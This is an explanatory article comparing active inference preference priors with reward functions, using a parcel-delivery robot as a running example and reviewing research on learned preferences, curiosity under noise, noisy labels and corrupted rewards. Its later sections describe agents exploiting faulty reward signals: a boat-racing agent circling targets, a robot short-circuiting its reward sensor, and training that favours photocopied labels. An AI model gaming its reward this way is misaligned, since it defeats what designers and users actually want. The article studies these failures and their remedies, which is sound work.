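Every robot starts with route 2. About 8% deliver their first seven parcels, switch to route 1, and stay with it, because each delivery strengthens their preference for delivery. Another 9% fail on their first two trips and then stay in the mail room, where each undelivered parcel strengthens their preference for not delivering. Most of the others keep using the faulty door, because their preferences come to match its failure rate.

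### Agents that learned to prefer holes

Sajid, Ball and colleagues ran a similar experiment on a simulated frozen lake, a three-by-three grid. The agent starts in the top left corner. A Frisbee and a hole occupy the right-hand square of the middle row and the middle square of the bottom row, in either order. The agent can move up, down, left or right, and it observes its position and a score, which is positive at the Frisbee, negative in the hole and neutral elsewhere. Once it reaches the Frisbee or the hole, it can't leave that square.

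The researchers wrote $C$ by hand in the standard version, which they also used for trials with a moving goal. They made a positive score $e^8$ (about 3,000) times as probable as a negative one. An agent with no preferences and no way to learn any reached the Frisbee about half the time and fell into the hole the other half. This was reasonable for an agent acting only to gain information, because finding either one reveals where the other is.

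The researchers then let agents learn $C$ by counting outcomes. Some agents found the hole first. They couldn't get out, so they kept observing the negative score until they ran out of moves, and they learned to prefer that score. Others found the Frisbee and learned to prefer it. In another 10 simulations, agents learned both their preferences and how observations depend on states. Curiosity initially made every square attractive to them, but after five trials they went straight to the hole.

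Falling into a hole added more observations to the count than crossing a safe square, because the agent then observed the hole for the rest of the episode. The agent therefore learned to prefer lasting outcomes, and the only ones in this lake were reaching the Frisbee and falling into a hole.

Sajid, Ball and colleagues describe the agent as concluding that it is "the sort of creature that enjoys spending time in holes". They consider such an agent successful if it can "learn and then maintain a consistent set of behaviors over time". In their view, the ultimate goal in active inference is to persist as a coherent kind of agent, and an agent that reliably seeks out holes does that. They add that such preferences would be "clearly undesirable" in an agent meant to pursue a reward specified in advance.

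A designer usually wants the agent to do something specified in advance. By the paper's definition, a robot that always stays in the mail room is as successful as one that always delivers, so the definition can't help a designer choose between them. The definition makes more sense for animals, but even there it relies on holes doing no damage in the simulation, because a real animal that learned to prefer falling through ice would not survive for long.

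### Grey walls and shifting preferences

The same method produced similar results in larger environments. *Exploration and preference satisfaction trade-off in reward-free learning* (Sajid, Tigas and colleagues, 2021) describes an agent called Pepper, which first learns a neural-network model of its world from random actions. The model is then frozen, and Pepper updates its preferences after each episode. It receives no reward at any stage.

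On a larger frozen lake with a fixed map, the agents grew more confident in their preferences and kept to a small area. They explored most when the map changed every 20 steps. When it changed at every step, they learned to prefer two locations and went directly to one of them, whatever the map looked like. Agents that learned preferences over scores often came to prefer the neutral score, because neutral squares covered most of the map.

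In a simulated room with coloured floor tiles, the agents quickly developed a strong preference for looking at the grey walls, because the walls were common and easy to predict. An agent that started next to a wall stayed there. A hand-written prior $C$ is supposed to keep an agent out of the dark room, but these agents learned to prefer something much like it.

Sajid, Tigas and colleagues acknowledge that without a reward, the designer has no clear way to tell the agent what to do. They advise against using Pepper where someone needs to control the agent's behaviour, as in a self-driving car, unless people supervise how the agent forms precise preferences. They also found that removing some of the accumulated counts kept agents exploring, so forgetting can prevent early experiences from permanently fixing an agent's preferences.

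A later agent, Nore, uses another method to keep its preferences from becoming fixed. Sajid, Tigas and colleagues (2022) combined a random 30% of the agent's real memories with imagined experiences in which it sought out novelty. A neural network then selected from these memories and was trained to keep the preferences spread over many states. On the frozen lake, Nore's preferences continued to shift, and it explored more than Pepper at two intermediate levels of volatility, where the map changed but not at every step. The method may help an agent gather varied experience before someone gives it a task, but it doesn't give the designer more control over what the agent prefers, and shifting preferences are hard to rely on.

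### Learning only from successes

Nguyen and colleagues' agent learns preferences from both an expert's behaviour and its own, but only from episodes that succeeded. It begins with five demonstrations and adds its own successes as it practises. From these it learns to predict which state a successful attempt would reach next. An agent that learned this way on the frozen lake would not come to prefer the hole, provided falling in counted as failure.

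The agent also receives a reward from its environment, which lets it improve on poor demonstrations. Let $r^o$ be the reward it predicts for the states its planned actions lead to, and $r^p$ the reward it predicts for the states it has learned to prefer. It trains on

$$R = r^o - (r^p - r^o) + \alpha H$$

The term in brackets is the "preference regret". The last term is a small bonus for uncertainty about the next state, with $\alpha$ about 0.0003. Ignoring the bonus, if the preferred states have a predicted value of 0.8 and the plan has 0.5, the plan scores 0.2. If the demonstrations were poor and the preferred states have a predicted value of 0.3, the plan scores 0.7. The agent therefore has a reason to follow good demonstrations and depart from bad ones.

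Nguyen and colleagues tested this on 32 simulated tasks, such as opening a drawer or pressing a button, and added noise or moved the goal to make errors accumulate. Their agent had or tied for the highest success rate on every task. Agents that only copied the demonstrations and their own successes tied with it on one task and did worse on the other 31. But the researchers ran each agent only four times per task, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance. Their agent also succeeded only 8% of the time at inserting a peg and 30% at a soccer task. On a robot called the 7bot, it succeeded at reaching for a target 34% of the time, compared with 29% for the best alternative.

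These results are much better than a preference for holes or grey walls, but they depend on a reward that identifies success correctly. If the parcel robot counted every barcode scan at the desk as a success, it would also learn its preferences from the times it scanned photocopied labels.

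## Converting rewards into priors and back

A designer who has already written a reward function can turn it into a preference prior with a formula. In the version that Da Costa and colleagues use, an outcome $x$ with reward $R(x)$ gets the probability

$$C(x) = \frac{e^{\beta R(x)}}{\sum_{x'} e^{\beta R(x')}}$$

The preference strength, $\beta$, is a positive number that the designer chooses. If the reward for delivery is 1 higher than the reward for failure, $C$ makes delivery $e^{\beta}$ times as probable as failure (2.7 times at $\beta = 1$ and 148 times at $\beta = 5$). The formula also covers whole trips. The rewards along a trip add up, so the trip's probability is the product of the probabilities of its states.

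Taking the logarithm reverses the conversion:

$$R(x) = \frac{1}{\beta} \ln C(x) + \text{constant}$$

The parcel robot's original $C$, with 0.95 on success and 0.05 on failure, makes success 19 times as probable as failure, and $\ln 19$ is 2.94. Rewards of 1 and 0 with $\beta = 2.94$ fit this $C$, and so do rewards of 2.94 and 0 with $\beta = 1$. Only the product $\beta R$ can be recovered from $C$, just as only the product of $\kappa$ and a person's reward can be inferred from their behaviour.

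Scale therefore matters more in a prior than in a reward. Multiplying every reward by 100 doesn't change what a reward-maximising robot does, but if the designer leaves $\beta$ at 1, it raises the prior's probability of delivery in $C$ from 0.731 to almost exactly 1.

### What matching adds to reward

Substituting the formula for $C$ into the KL divergence shows what an agent does when it matches a converted reward. If $Q$ is the forecast for a plan and $Z$ is the sum in the denominator of $C$, then

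$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q \,\|\, C) = -\beta\,\mathbb{E}_Q[R(x)] - H[Q] + \ln Z$$

Since $\ln Z$ is the same for every plan, minimising the divergence means maximising $\beta\,\mathbb{E}_Q[R] + H[Q]$, which is $\beta$ times the expected reward, plus the entropy of the outcomes. The agent gives up some reward for more varied outcomes, at a rate set by $\beta$. An agent that could produce any distribution over outcomes would produce $C$ itself, and so would choose among outcomes like a Boltzmann-rational person with $\kappa = \beta$.

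Suppose the parcel robot can see whether the parcel has arrived, so that ambiguity is zero and only risk counts:

| $\beta$ | $C$ for "delivered" | Risk, route 1 | Risk, route 2 | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.313 | 0.002 | Route 2 |
| 2.04 | 0.885 | 0.12 | 0.12 | Either |
| 5 | 0.993 | 0.007 | 0.90 | Route 1 |

At $\beta = 1$ the robot chooses route 2, which fails 30% of the time, although its prior came from a reward that favours delivery. Route 1's expected reward is higher by 0.3, which contributes $0.3\beta$ in its favour. Route 2's entropy is higher by 0.611 nats because its outcome is uncertain. These advantages are equal when $\beta$ is about 2.04, which corresponds to a prior probability of 0.88 for delivery. The robot switched routes at the same probability when its designer wrote $C$ by hand.

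No reward for the two outcomes would produce the behaviour at $\beta = 1$. The expected reward of a gamble always lies between the rewards of its outcomes, so a reward maximiser never ranks a gamble above both of them. The matching robot ranks route 2 above both, because its risk is 0.002 for route 2, 0.313 for certain delivery and 1.313 for certain failure. This violates the independence axiom, one of the five that Bowling and colleagues showed a reward function requires. The formula therefore converts the numbers in a specification without preserving the behaviour. A reward maximiser given the logarithm of this $C$ as its reward would use route 1.

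With $n$ possible outcomes, entropy cannot exceed $\ln n$, so matching loses at most $(\ln n)/\beta$ in expected reward, and a larger $\beta$ lowers this limit. But no single value of $\beta$ guarantees the best choice in every building. If deliveries by route 2 succeeded 90% of the time, $\beta$ would have to exceed 3.25 for the robot to prefer route 1, and at 99% it would have to exceed 5.6.

The right value also depends on how finely the designer describes the outcomes. Suppose the designer replaces "not delivered" with a list of ten places where the parcel might end up, all equally likely and with a reward of 0. The entropy of route 2 rises to 1.30 nats, and the robot now switches routes at $\beta = 4.3$. A robot with $\beta = 3$ would take route 1 under the short description and route 2 under the long one, although the rewards and routes are the same.

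### Planning more than one step ahead

As $\beta$ grows, the reward term outweighs the entropy term. Da Costa and colleagues prove that in the limit, any action sequence that minimises expected free energy also maximises expected reward. If several sequences tie, the agent picks one whose future states vary most, which they describe as keeping its options open.

In practice $\beta$ has to be finite, because under a perfectly hard goal every plan that might fail has infinite risk. With a large but finite $\beta$, the risk grows roughly in proportion to the failure rate, so the robot can still rank its plans.

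The best action sequence can earn less than the best policy. Da Costa and colleagues show that the standard form of active inference is optimal when planning one step ahead, but not further. The standard agent gives each action sequence a weight of $e^{-G}$, adds up the weights of the sequences that begin with each action, and takes the action with the highest total. These totals include sequences that the agent would abandon once it saw which state it had reached.

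Suppose the parcel robot must choose between a west corridor and an east corridor. The west corridor leads to a lift and a staircase. Each day exactly one of them is open, with each equally likely, and the robot can see which when it gets there. The east corridor delivers the parcel 80% of the time, whatever the robot does next. As fixed sequences, "west, then lift" and "west, then stairs" each deliver only 50% of the time, so with a large $\beta$ the standard agent goes east. But a robot that went west, looked, and took whichever was open would always deliver. Replanning after each step doesn't help, because the robot is already in the east corridor when it replans.

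Backward induction solves this problem by starting with the last decision and working back to the first. Ernst Zermelo developed it in 1913 to prove that chess has optimal strategies. The robot first works out that it should take the lift if it is open and the stairs if they are open. Going west then guarantees delivery, which makes it better than going east.

Sophisticated inference plans in this way. It scores an action by

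$$G(a_t \mid s_t) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(Q(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t) \,\|\, C(s_{t+1})\big) + \mathbb{E}\big[G(a_{t+1} \mid s_{t+1})\big]$$

where $a_{t+1}$ is the action with the lowest score in whatever state the agent reaches. Da Costa and colleagues prove that as $\beta$ goes to infinity, this coincides with backward induction, so the agent maximises reward over any finite number of steps.

Both results assume that the agent knows how its actions change the world. They extend to hidden states if the agent's beliefs are exactly what Bayes' rule would give. The published algorithm for sophisticated inference generally approximates those beliefs, so its performance depends on how good the approximation is. Where the theorems hold in full, a designer can make an active inference agent behave like a reward maximiser by making its preferences strong enough. The prior then only breaks ties, so the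 theorems are not a reason to choose priors over rewards.

### Control as inference

Another way to turn a reward into probabilities is control as inference, which researchers such as Emanuel Todorov and Sergey Levine helped develop. It adds a variable to the agent's model that records whether each step was "optimal", with a probability proportional to $e^{\beta R}$, and then infers which actions the agent would have taken if every step had been optimal. This puts the reward in a likelihood, the probability of "optimal" given the state and action, whereas active inference puts it in a prior over observations. *On the Relationship Between Active Inference and Control as Inference* (2020) draws this contrast, and *Generalised Bellman recurrence and three dualities in sequential decision-making* (2026) still treats it as the main difference between the frameworks. According to *Applications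 of the Free Energy Principle to Machine Learning and Neuroscience* (2021), control as inference keeps the agent's perception separate from its rewards, while active inference blends the two in one biased model. Some active inference agents do blend them, but the parcel robot keeps its forecasts separate from $C$. Da Costa and colleagues add that control as inference roughly minimises risk alone, so it lacks the drive to seek information that active inference gets from also minimising ambiguity.

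### Information gain in place of foresight

*Value of Information and Reward Specification in Active Inference and POMDPs* (Wei, 2024) examines whether that drive helps an agent earn reward. Wei's standard of comparison is the Bayes-optimal policy, which plans to maximise expected reward, taking into account that it will learn from later observations. This policy needs no curiosity bonus. In the example above, it goes west because seeing which way is open raises the chance of delivery from 50% to 100%.

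The standard active inference agent plans as if it would never observe anything again, and then adds information gain to its score. Wei argues that the addition partly makes up for the missing foresight. If the designer converts a reward into $C$ with strength $\beta$, each step is worth

$$\mathbb{E}[R] + \frac{1}{\beta}\,\text{(information gain)}$$

Seeing whether the lift or the stairs are open yields $\ln 2$, or 0.69 nats, of information. Counting only that information, going west scores $0.5 + 0.69/\beta$ and going east scores 0.8, so the robot goes west if $\beta$ is below 2.3. If $\beta$ is higher, meaning its preferences are stronger, the information bonus is too small and the robot goes east.

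Weak preferences help here, but they do harm on the original two routes. Suppose the robot again relies on the scanner that is right 90% of the time, with a reward of 1 for a beep. Route 1 gives an expected reward of 0.9, and Route 2 gives 0.66 plus an information gain of 0.32 nats. If $\beta$ is below 1.3, the robot takes the faulty route for information it can't use, because the bonus depends only on how much it learns.

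Wei proves a bound on how much reward the agent loses. Let $J^*$ be the expected total reward of the Bayes-optimal policy, $J_{\text{open}}$ that of an agent that plans without expecting observations, and $J_{\text{EFE}}$ that of the same agent with the information bonus. Then

$$J^* - J_{\text{open}} \le \frac{\varepsilon}{1-\gamma} + \frac{(k+1)\,\gamma R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\, I$$

$$J^* - J_{\text{EFE}} \le \frac{\varepsilon}{1-\gamma} + \frac{(k+1)\,\gamma R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\, I - \frac{k+1}{1-\gamma}\, I$$

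Here $I$ is the average information gain per step under the best policy, $\gamma$ is the discount factor, and $R_{\max}$ is the size of the largest reward. The number $\varepsilon$ measures how far the agent underrates the best policy's actions, and $k$ limits how much more often the agent reaches any situation than the best policy does. The bonus lowers the bound by the last term.

With $\gamma = 0.95$ and $R_{\max} = 1$, that term removes about 5% of the part of the bound that depends on information. Wei calls his bounds conservative, and this one is very loose. He assumes that every step yields at least 2 nats of information, and $k$ is at least 1, so the bound is still more than 1,400, although no two policies in such a problem can differ by more than 40. Reducing an upper bound on the loss doesn't prove that the loss itself is lower, so the theorem supports Wei's explanation of what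 information gain is for but is little help in predicting how well a particular agent will perform.

The theorem also assumes that the designer has made the preferences strong enough for the reward from a new observation to exceed the information bonus the agent loses once it is no longer uncertain. Otherwise, Wei warns, the information may distract the agent from its task. A bonus for learning is highest where the agent knows least, whereas an ordinary reward never makes ignorance valuable in itself.

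Sophisticated inference already plans on the assumption that the agent will observe and learn, as the Bayes-optimal policy does, so it doesn't need an information-gain term as a substitute for foresight. Its score still includes one, and Wei identifies this term as what breaks the equivalence with the Bayes-optimal policy. The designer can shrink the term by raising $\beta$, but how far depends on how much there is to learn in the environment.

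Wei's agents know how the world works and are uncertain only about its current state. Kandemir and Çelikok (2026), in *What Information Buys in Active Inference*, study agents that must learn how their actions change the world. They measure regret, the total reward an agent loses over many episodes compared with one that knew the environment from the start. If regret grows in proportion to the number of episodes, the agent keeps making mistakes that lose it reward.

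They prove that this can happen to active inference agents with a fixed reward. After $N$ tries of an action, an agent's estimate of its value is typically off by an amount proportional to $1/\sqrt{N}$, but the bonus for the information gained from another try shrinks in proportion to $1/N$. After 100 tries, the error has fallen to a tenth of its initial size and the bonus to a hundredth. If the robot's first tries of a good route go badly, the bonus may be too small to get it to try that route again. It then stays with a worse route and never collects the data that would correct its estimate.

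Using the square root of the information gain, suitably scaled, fixes the problem, so that regret grows only with the square root of the number of steps. However, this guarantee is no better than that of Bayes-UCBVI, a reinforcement learning method that explores according to its uncertainty about reward. Information gain has an advantage when the goals change in response to the agent's data, because what the agent has learned about the world remains useful for any goal. For a designer with one fixed objective, such as delivering parcels, the result counts against relying on information gain. Kandemir and Çelikok note that the core theory doesn't specify the exchange rate between information and reward, so somebody has to choose it.

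### Whether a prior avoids reward design

*Active Inference for Physical AI Agents* (de Vries, 2026), an engineering paper about robots, lists as one advantage of a preference prior that it "avoids a separate reward-design layer". The paper argues that it is notoriously hard to write a reward that works in all the conditions a robot will meet. An active inference agent minimises the same quantity, free energy, in every task. Its preferences are part of its model of the world, and it can learn them from experience. Sajid, Ball and colleagues likewise wrote that active inference "bypasses" the problem of badly specified rewards by replacing rewards with prior beliefs about preferred outcomes.

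The instruction to maximise expected reward is the same in every task, and so is the free energy formula. The task-specific part is $R$ in the first case and $C$ in the second. De Vries assumes for most of the paper that the practitioner specifies the preference model. His ideal is a cleaning robot whose designer would supply only high-level constraints, such as the desired future states, and leave the robot to learn the rest of the model. Those desired states would still be an objective that the designer had to get right.

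A prior requires the designer to make one more decision than a reward does. For a robot that makes a single choice, the zero point and scale of the reward don't affect what it chooses. With two outcomes, the designer only has to say that delivery is better than failure. To write $C$, the designer must also say how much more probable delivery should be. For $n$ outcomes, $n-2$ numbers matter in a reward and $n-1$ in a prior.

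In practice, the prior is often derived from an existing reward. According to Torresan and colleagues, researchers who put active inference agents into reinforcement learning environments commonly treat the environment's reward signal as the observation the agent should prefer. Whoever designed that signal has already specified the objective, and any mistakes in it, such as rewarding barcode scans instead of deliveries, carry over to the prior.

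De Vries's argument about uncertainty is stronger. Active inference combines goals and exploration in one score, while reinforcement learning often adds exploration separately. He also objects that a standard reinforcement learning agent has no principled way to resolve doubts about whether its reward is correct. This objection is fair to standard agents, but the methods of Ramachandran and Amir and of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues infer a posterior over rewards. De Vries offers no benchmark comparisons and calls the engineering case for active inference "largely unvalidated".

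Sajid, Ball and colleagues did run a comparison, on the same frozen lake where other agents had learned to prefer holes. They varied the rewards for the Frisbee, the hole and the other squares, and translated each set into prior preferences with matching relative weights. A reward of −100, for example, became a log preference of $-\ln 5$. They then compared active inference with a Bayesian reinforcement learning agent, which also kept a model of the lake and beliefs about where the reward was, and with Q-learning, a simpler method that learns the value of each action by trial and error. They ran 100 agents of each kind for 100 episodes. The table gives the percentage of episodes in which the agents reached the Frisbee:

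| Frisbee | Hole | Other squares | Q-learning | Bayesian RL | Active inference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | −100 | 0 | 95.6 | 99.8 | 99.5 |
| 100 | 0 | −10 | 96.0 | 99.9 | 99.5 |
| 100 | −100 | −10 | 96.5 | 99.8 | 99.6 |
| 100 | 0 | 0 | 95.3 | 99.7 | 99.5 |
| 0 | −100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 39.9 | 44.0 |

Whenever the Frisbee had a positive reward, the two Bayesian agents behaved almost identically, and both reached it in about three moves. Sajid, Ball and colleagues conclude that the two approaches are implicitly equivalent if one treats prior preferences as a reward function. They caution that the lake doesn't represent all environments, and that the agents might behave differently in a maze with a noisy distraction and no reward.

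The agents also had little opportunity to differ on the lake. Moves almost always worked, so once an agent knew where the Frisbee was, each plan led to a nearly certain outcome. A certain outcome has no entropy, so its risk is $-\ln C$, which ranks plans exactly as the reward does for any positive $\beta$. Matching and maximising differ only when some plans have uncertain outcomes, as route 2 does for the parcel robot.

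In the run that penalised only the hole, nothing in the objective favoured the Frisbee, so both Bayesian agents avoided both squares where the hole might be and wandered until they ran out of moves. Q-learning also scored zero. The designer had mistakenly left out the goal, and expressing the objective as a prior did not correct that error.

Active inference did much better in another test, in which the researchers swapped the Frisbee and the hole five times over 500 episodes. It scored 98.9 on average, compared with 64.4 for Bayesian reinforcement learning and about 66 for the better version of Q-learning. The active inference agent's model already included the possibility of a swap, so after one failure it inferred what had happened. The Bayesian reinforcement learning agent's model did not, so it had to unlearn hundreds of episodes of evidence. Sajid, Ball and colleagues acknowledge that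 a reinforcement learning agent with explicit beliefs about the two arrangements might do as well. Since the reward and the prior both favoured the Frisbee, the active inference agent's advantage probably came from what the designers had built into its model of the lake.

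## Testing the specification against noise

A specification that sends the parcel robot along the right route in theory can still fail in a building where scanners misread labels, doors jam and people change desks. Noise, meaning variation the agent can't predict, can enter in five places, and each needs its own test.

| Kind of noise | Example | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Noisy sensors | The scanner misses a parcel on the desk | Raise the scanner's error rate and see whether the robot changes route |
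| Random dynamics | The door on route 2 jams on some days | Try many jam rates, including very low ones |
| Random errors in the reward | A delivery sometimes earns 0 | Add errors to the reward and count the extra trips the robot needs to learn |
| Random errors in human labels | A colleague clicks on the wrong clip | Swap a fixed share of the answers |
| A moving goal | The recipient changes desks | Move the goal and count the trips until the robot recovers |

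A designer should change one of these at a time, repeat each run with different random seeds, and give every agent in a comparison the same information about the world.

### Noisy sensors

A robot can cope with an unreliable scanner if its model contains the right error rate. Suppose it takes a route that delivers 95% of the time, the scanner at the end is wrong 10% of the time, and the robot hears no beep. Bayes' rule gives a 32% chance that the parcel is missing. If the error rate in its model were zero, the robot would treat the parcel as certainly missing, and in 68% of such cases it would go back for a parcel that was already on the desk. Scanning three times and taking the majority result cuts the error rate from 10% to 2.8%, but only if the errors are independent, which they may not be if a scratched lens misreads the same label every time.

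An active inference agent may change its route because of a noisy sensor even when its model includes the correct error rate. Suppose the designer defines preferences over the parcel's location and converts the reward with $\beta = 5$, so that $C$ gives "delivered" a probability of 0.993. Route 1 always delivers, but its scanner misreads 10% of the time. A third route delivers 95% of the time, and its scanner never misreads.

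| | Route 1 | Route 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Risk | 0.007 | 0.058 |
| Ambiguity | 0.325 | 0 |
| Expected free energy | 0.332 | 0.058 |

On risk alone, the robot would choose route 1, but ambiguity makes it choose route 3, where it loses one parcel in 20 in exchange for reliable readings. Those readings might be worth the loss if the robot then had to decide whether to go back for a lost parcel, but here the trip is over. The robot would prefer route 1 only if $\beta$ were above about 10.5, or above 38 if route 3 delivered 99% of the time.

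A robot that maximises a reward for delivery takes route 1, because the scanner's errors don't affect whether the parcel arrives. A robot rewarded for a beep also takes route 3, because that route is worth 0.95 and route 1 is worth 0.9. The test therefore has to cover the variable that the designer scores, whichever form the objective takes.

### Random dynamics

Testing at a single noise level can miss a fault, because a robot that matches $C$ needs stronger preferences to keep choosing route 1 as route 2 becomes more reliable. If $\beta$ is again 5 and only risk counts, the robot correctly takes route 1 when the door jams on 30% or 5% of days, but switches to route 2 when the door jams on fewer than about 1.8% of days. It then loses at most one parcel in 55, which may be tolerable but would matter more if a failure meant a collision.

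Akgül, Baykal and colleagues (2026), in *Distributional Active Inference*, tested a method based on active inference on larger tasks. They started from distributional reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns the whole distribution of its future reward and not only the average. They then added a component from active inference that groups similar situations together. In one test, RiverSwim, an agent swims along a line of positions towards a reward at the far end, and the current sometimes holds it in place or pushes it back at random. In a harder version, the agent sees a two-dimensional grid and isn't told that only one dimension matters. As the river got longer, two standard reinforcement learning methods failed on the harder version, while the new method kept working. On the ordinary river, where grouping gave no advantage, all three performed similarly over long distances.

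The researchers also ranked several methods on 19 simulated robot control tasks, with 1 as the best rank. These are the average ranks for final reward:

| Tasks | With active inference | Same method without it | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 with soft robots | 1.6 | 2.0 | 2.8 |
| 7 with jointed robots | 1.5 | 2.6 | 2.8 |
| 5 with jointed robots and camera images | 2.0 | 3.8 | 2.8 |

The addition increased computing time by about 12%. These are good results for a control method, but they are weak evidence about preference priors, because the agent's preferred distribution comes from an ordinary reward and its objective has no explicit expected free energy or information gain. The tests on the 19 tasks also measured general performance and didn't vary the amount of noise.

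### Agents that watch static

Randomness causes a different problem for agents that seek out novelty. Designers often add a curiosity bonus when rewards are rare, and a simple version rewards the agent for observations it failed to predict. If the building has a television showing static, the agent can't predict any frame, so it may stop and watch indefinitely. Sensor noise can have the same effect. In *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, Hou, An and Du (2025) trace this noisy-television problem to a confusion between uncertainty that more data would reduce and uncertainty that no amount of data can reduce.

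*Curiosity-Critic* (2026) reports that a bonus for raw prediction error failed completely in a test world with noisy cells. Random network distillation, a popular novelty bonus that rewards an agent for observations unlike those it has been trained on, failed in the same way when given the noisy pixels. The success rate may not reveal the damage. In an experiment from *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL* (2025), adding a noisy television lowered the success rate by about 11% for an agent with this novelty bonus and by 8% for one that pursued a goal without it, but the novelty-seeking agent spent two to four times as long in the room with the television. A designer should therefore measure where the agent spends its time as well as whether it finishes.

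Hou and colleagues' remedy is to reward learning progress. If $\varepsilon_{\text{old}}$ is the logarithm of the prediction error before the model's latest update and $\varepsilon_{\text{new}}$ is the same quantity afterwards, the bonus is

$$r^i = \mathbb{E}[\varepsilon_{\text{old}}] - \varepsilon_{\text{new}}$$

An agent whose error in a new corridor falls from 0.8 to 0.3 gets a bonus of $\ln(0.8/0.3)$, or 0.98. Its error on static stays the same, so it gets no bonus there on average. The formula needs the expectation because a single old error may be high or low by luck. Hou and colleagues prove that a bonus based on a single sample can be negative even when the agent has learned something, so they train a second network to predict the average. *Curiosity-Critic* found a related fault in an older progress bonus that used single samples. That bonus rewarded the agent on noisy cells, and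 the agent ended up with a worse model, on average, than one that explored at random.

Under some assumptions about the noise, Hou and colleagues also prove that their bonus is zero exactly when the information gain is zero. Active inference already uses information gain, so in principle it avoids the trap. Suppose one screen always shows the same picture, another shows either of two pictures at random, and $C$ gives each picture a probability of 0.5. The constant screen has a risk of 0.69 and no ambiguity, while the random screen has no risk and an ambiguity of 0.69. The scores are equal, so the robot has no reason to prefer the random screen. If a programmer left out the ambiguity term, the robot would prefer the random screen.

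This protection depends on the model representing the screen as random. A robot gets a novelty bonus for watching until it has learned how often each picture appears. It may watch for much longer if its neural network keeps treating static as something it could learn to predict.

### Random errors in the reward

An agent that maximises expected reward is indifferent to errors that average zero in every state. If $R$ is the true reward and $\epsilon$ the error, then

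$$\mathbb{E}[R + \epsilon] = \mathbb{E}[R] + \mathbb{E}[\epsilon] = \mathbb{E}[R]$$

so every policy keeps its expected total and the best policy stays the best. Learning takes longer, though. Suppose the parcel robot has to find out from experience that route 1 is worth 1 and route 2 is worth 0.7. With accurate rewards, it needs about 9 trips on each route before the difference it measures is likely to be twice the typical error. If random errors with a standard deviation of 2 affect every reward, it needs about 365.

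Errors in a pass-or-fail reward usually don't average zero, since a delivery can only lose its reward and a failure can only gain one. They may still preserve the ranking. Let $\delta_{FN}$ be the chance that a success earns 0 and $\delta_{FP}$ the chance that a failure earns 1. A route that delivers with probability $p$ then has an expected reward of

$$\delta_{FP} + J p, \qquad J = 1 - \delta_{FN} - \delta_{FP}$$

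With both error rates at 10%, $J$ is 0.8, and route 1's advantage shrinks from 0.3 to 0.24. The ranking stays the same as long as $J$ is positive.

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, studied the same quantity in language models that receive a reward when their answers pass an automatic check. If $w$ is the share of wrong answers a model gives to a question, they derive that training changes it at the rate

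$$\dot w = -\eta\, \frac{J}{\sigma(w)}\, w^2 (1-w)^2$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\sigma(w)$ is the standard deviation of the reward. The sign of $J$ determines the direction. When $J$ is positive, wrong answers die out, and noise affects only how long this takes. When $J$ is zero, training has no systematic effect, and when it is negative, wrong answers take over. In experiments with a small model that wrote Python code, accuracy rose or fell according to the sign of $J$, as predicted.

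The mathematics also suggests first fixing the errors in which the checker rejects correct answers. Doubling the training time eventually cuts the remaining errors to a quarter if the checker never makes this mistake, but only halves them if it sometimes does. No checker helps if the model never produces a correct answer, because training then has no correct answers to reinforce.

The result assumes that all wrong answers to a question are equally likely to pass. The parcel robot's scanner breaks this assumption, because a lost parcel rarely makes it beep but a photocopied label nearly always does. If a flat photocopy scans 98% of the time and a crumpled label on a real parcel scans 90% of the time, $J$ for that pair is −0.08, and training favours the photocopy.

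### Corrupted rewards

A reward that is consistently too high in some places does not average out. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, model this by giving each state $s$ a function $f_s$ that turns the true reward $\dot R(s)$ into the observed one:

$$\hat R(s) = f_s\big(\dot R(s)\big)$$

In one example, an agent in a boat-racing game circled a lagoon, hitting the same targets over and over, and lost every race. In another, a house robot finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and produces the highest reading. Every reading there is equally wrong, so more experience only makes the robot more confident in its mistake.

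Without some assumption about the corruption, no agent can do well. For any true reward $\dot R$ between 0 and 1, some corruption makes the opposite reward, $1 - \dot R$, look the same to the agent. A parcel robot that sees a 1 after every delivery can't tell whether deliveries are good or whether they are bad and its sensor is inverted. Everitt and colleagues prove that, as a result, every policy's worst-case loss is at least half the largest possible.

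A Bayesian agent can do badly even if it treats the observed reward only as evidence and knows that corruption is rare. Everitt and colleagues construct cases in which at most two states are corrupt, good states are plentiful, and the agent can move freely between states. With $n$ states that might be corrupt, the agent can still lose $1 - 1/n$ of reward per step in the long run, out of a maximum possible loss of 1. It settles in the state that looks best, and because it can observe a state's reward only by being there, it can't learn from other states that the reading is wrong.

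Their main remedy is to let the agent learn about a state's reward from other states, through demonstrations, stories or occasional careful evaluations by people. If at most $q$ states distort what the agent observes, more than $2q$ viewpoints on each state are enough, because a majority of them must be right. With one faulty location, three viewpoints are enough, such as the desk scanner, a camera in the corridor and a report received in the mail room. One viewpoint is enough if the designer knows it is reliable. The guarantee covers only faults that depend on where the robot is when it receives the information. If all three viewpoints rely on the barcode alone, a photocopied label will cause the same error in each of them.

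A second remedy, quantilisation, has the agent choose at random among the states with high observed rewards. If 20 places have high readings and one of them is corrupt, the robot goes to the corrupt one 5% of the time, whereas a maximiser goes there every time if its reading is the highest. Quantilisation helps only when good states greatly outnumber corrupt ones.

The proofs are about rewards, but a preference prior over observations, $C$, has the same weakness. A robot whose $C$ favours beeps will favour a place where a faulty scanner beeps constantly. Interference that the agent itself causes is a separate danger.

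### Random errors in human labels

When people compare two outputs, a random error swaps the preferred one with the rejected one. If a person would prefer the first option with probability $p$, and each answer has a chance $\epsilon$ of being reversed, the data will show a preference for it with probability $\epsilon + (1-2\epsilon)p$. Suppose the desk is worth 2 points more than the locker, so people choose it 88% of the time. With 20% of answers reversed, the figure falls to 73%, which corresponds to a gap of about 1 point under the Bradley–Terry formula. The reward model underestimates the gap but still ranks the desk above the locker, much as it would with a wrong $\kappa$.

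Real error rates may be higher than 20%. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimates that 39% of the labels in HH-RLHF, a public dataset of human comparisons, are noisy. At that rate, it takes at least 20 times as many comparisons to measure a preference as precisely as with clean labels. However, such an estimate can count sincere minority opinions as errors.

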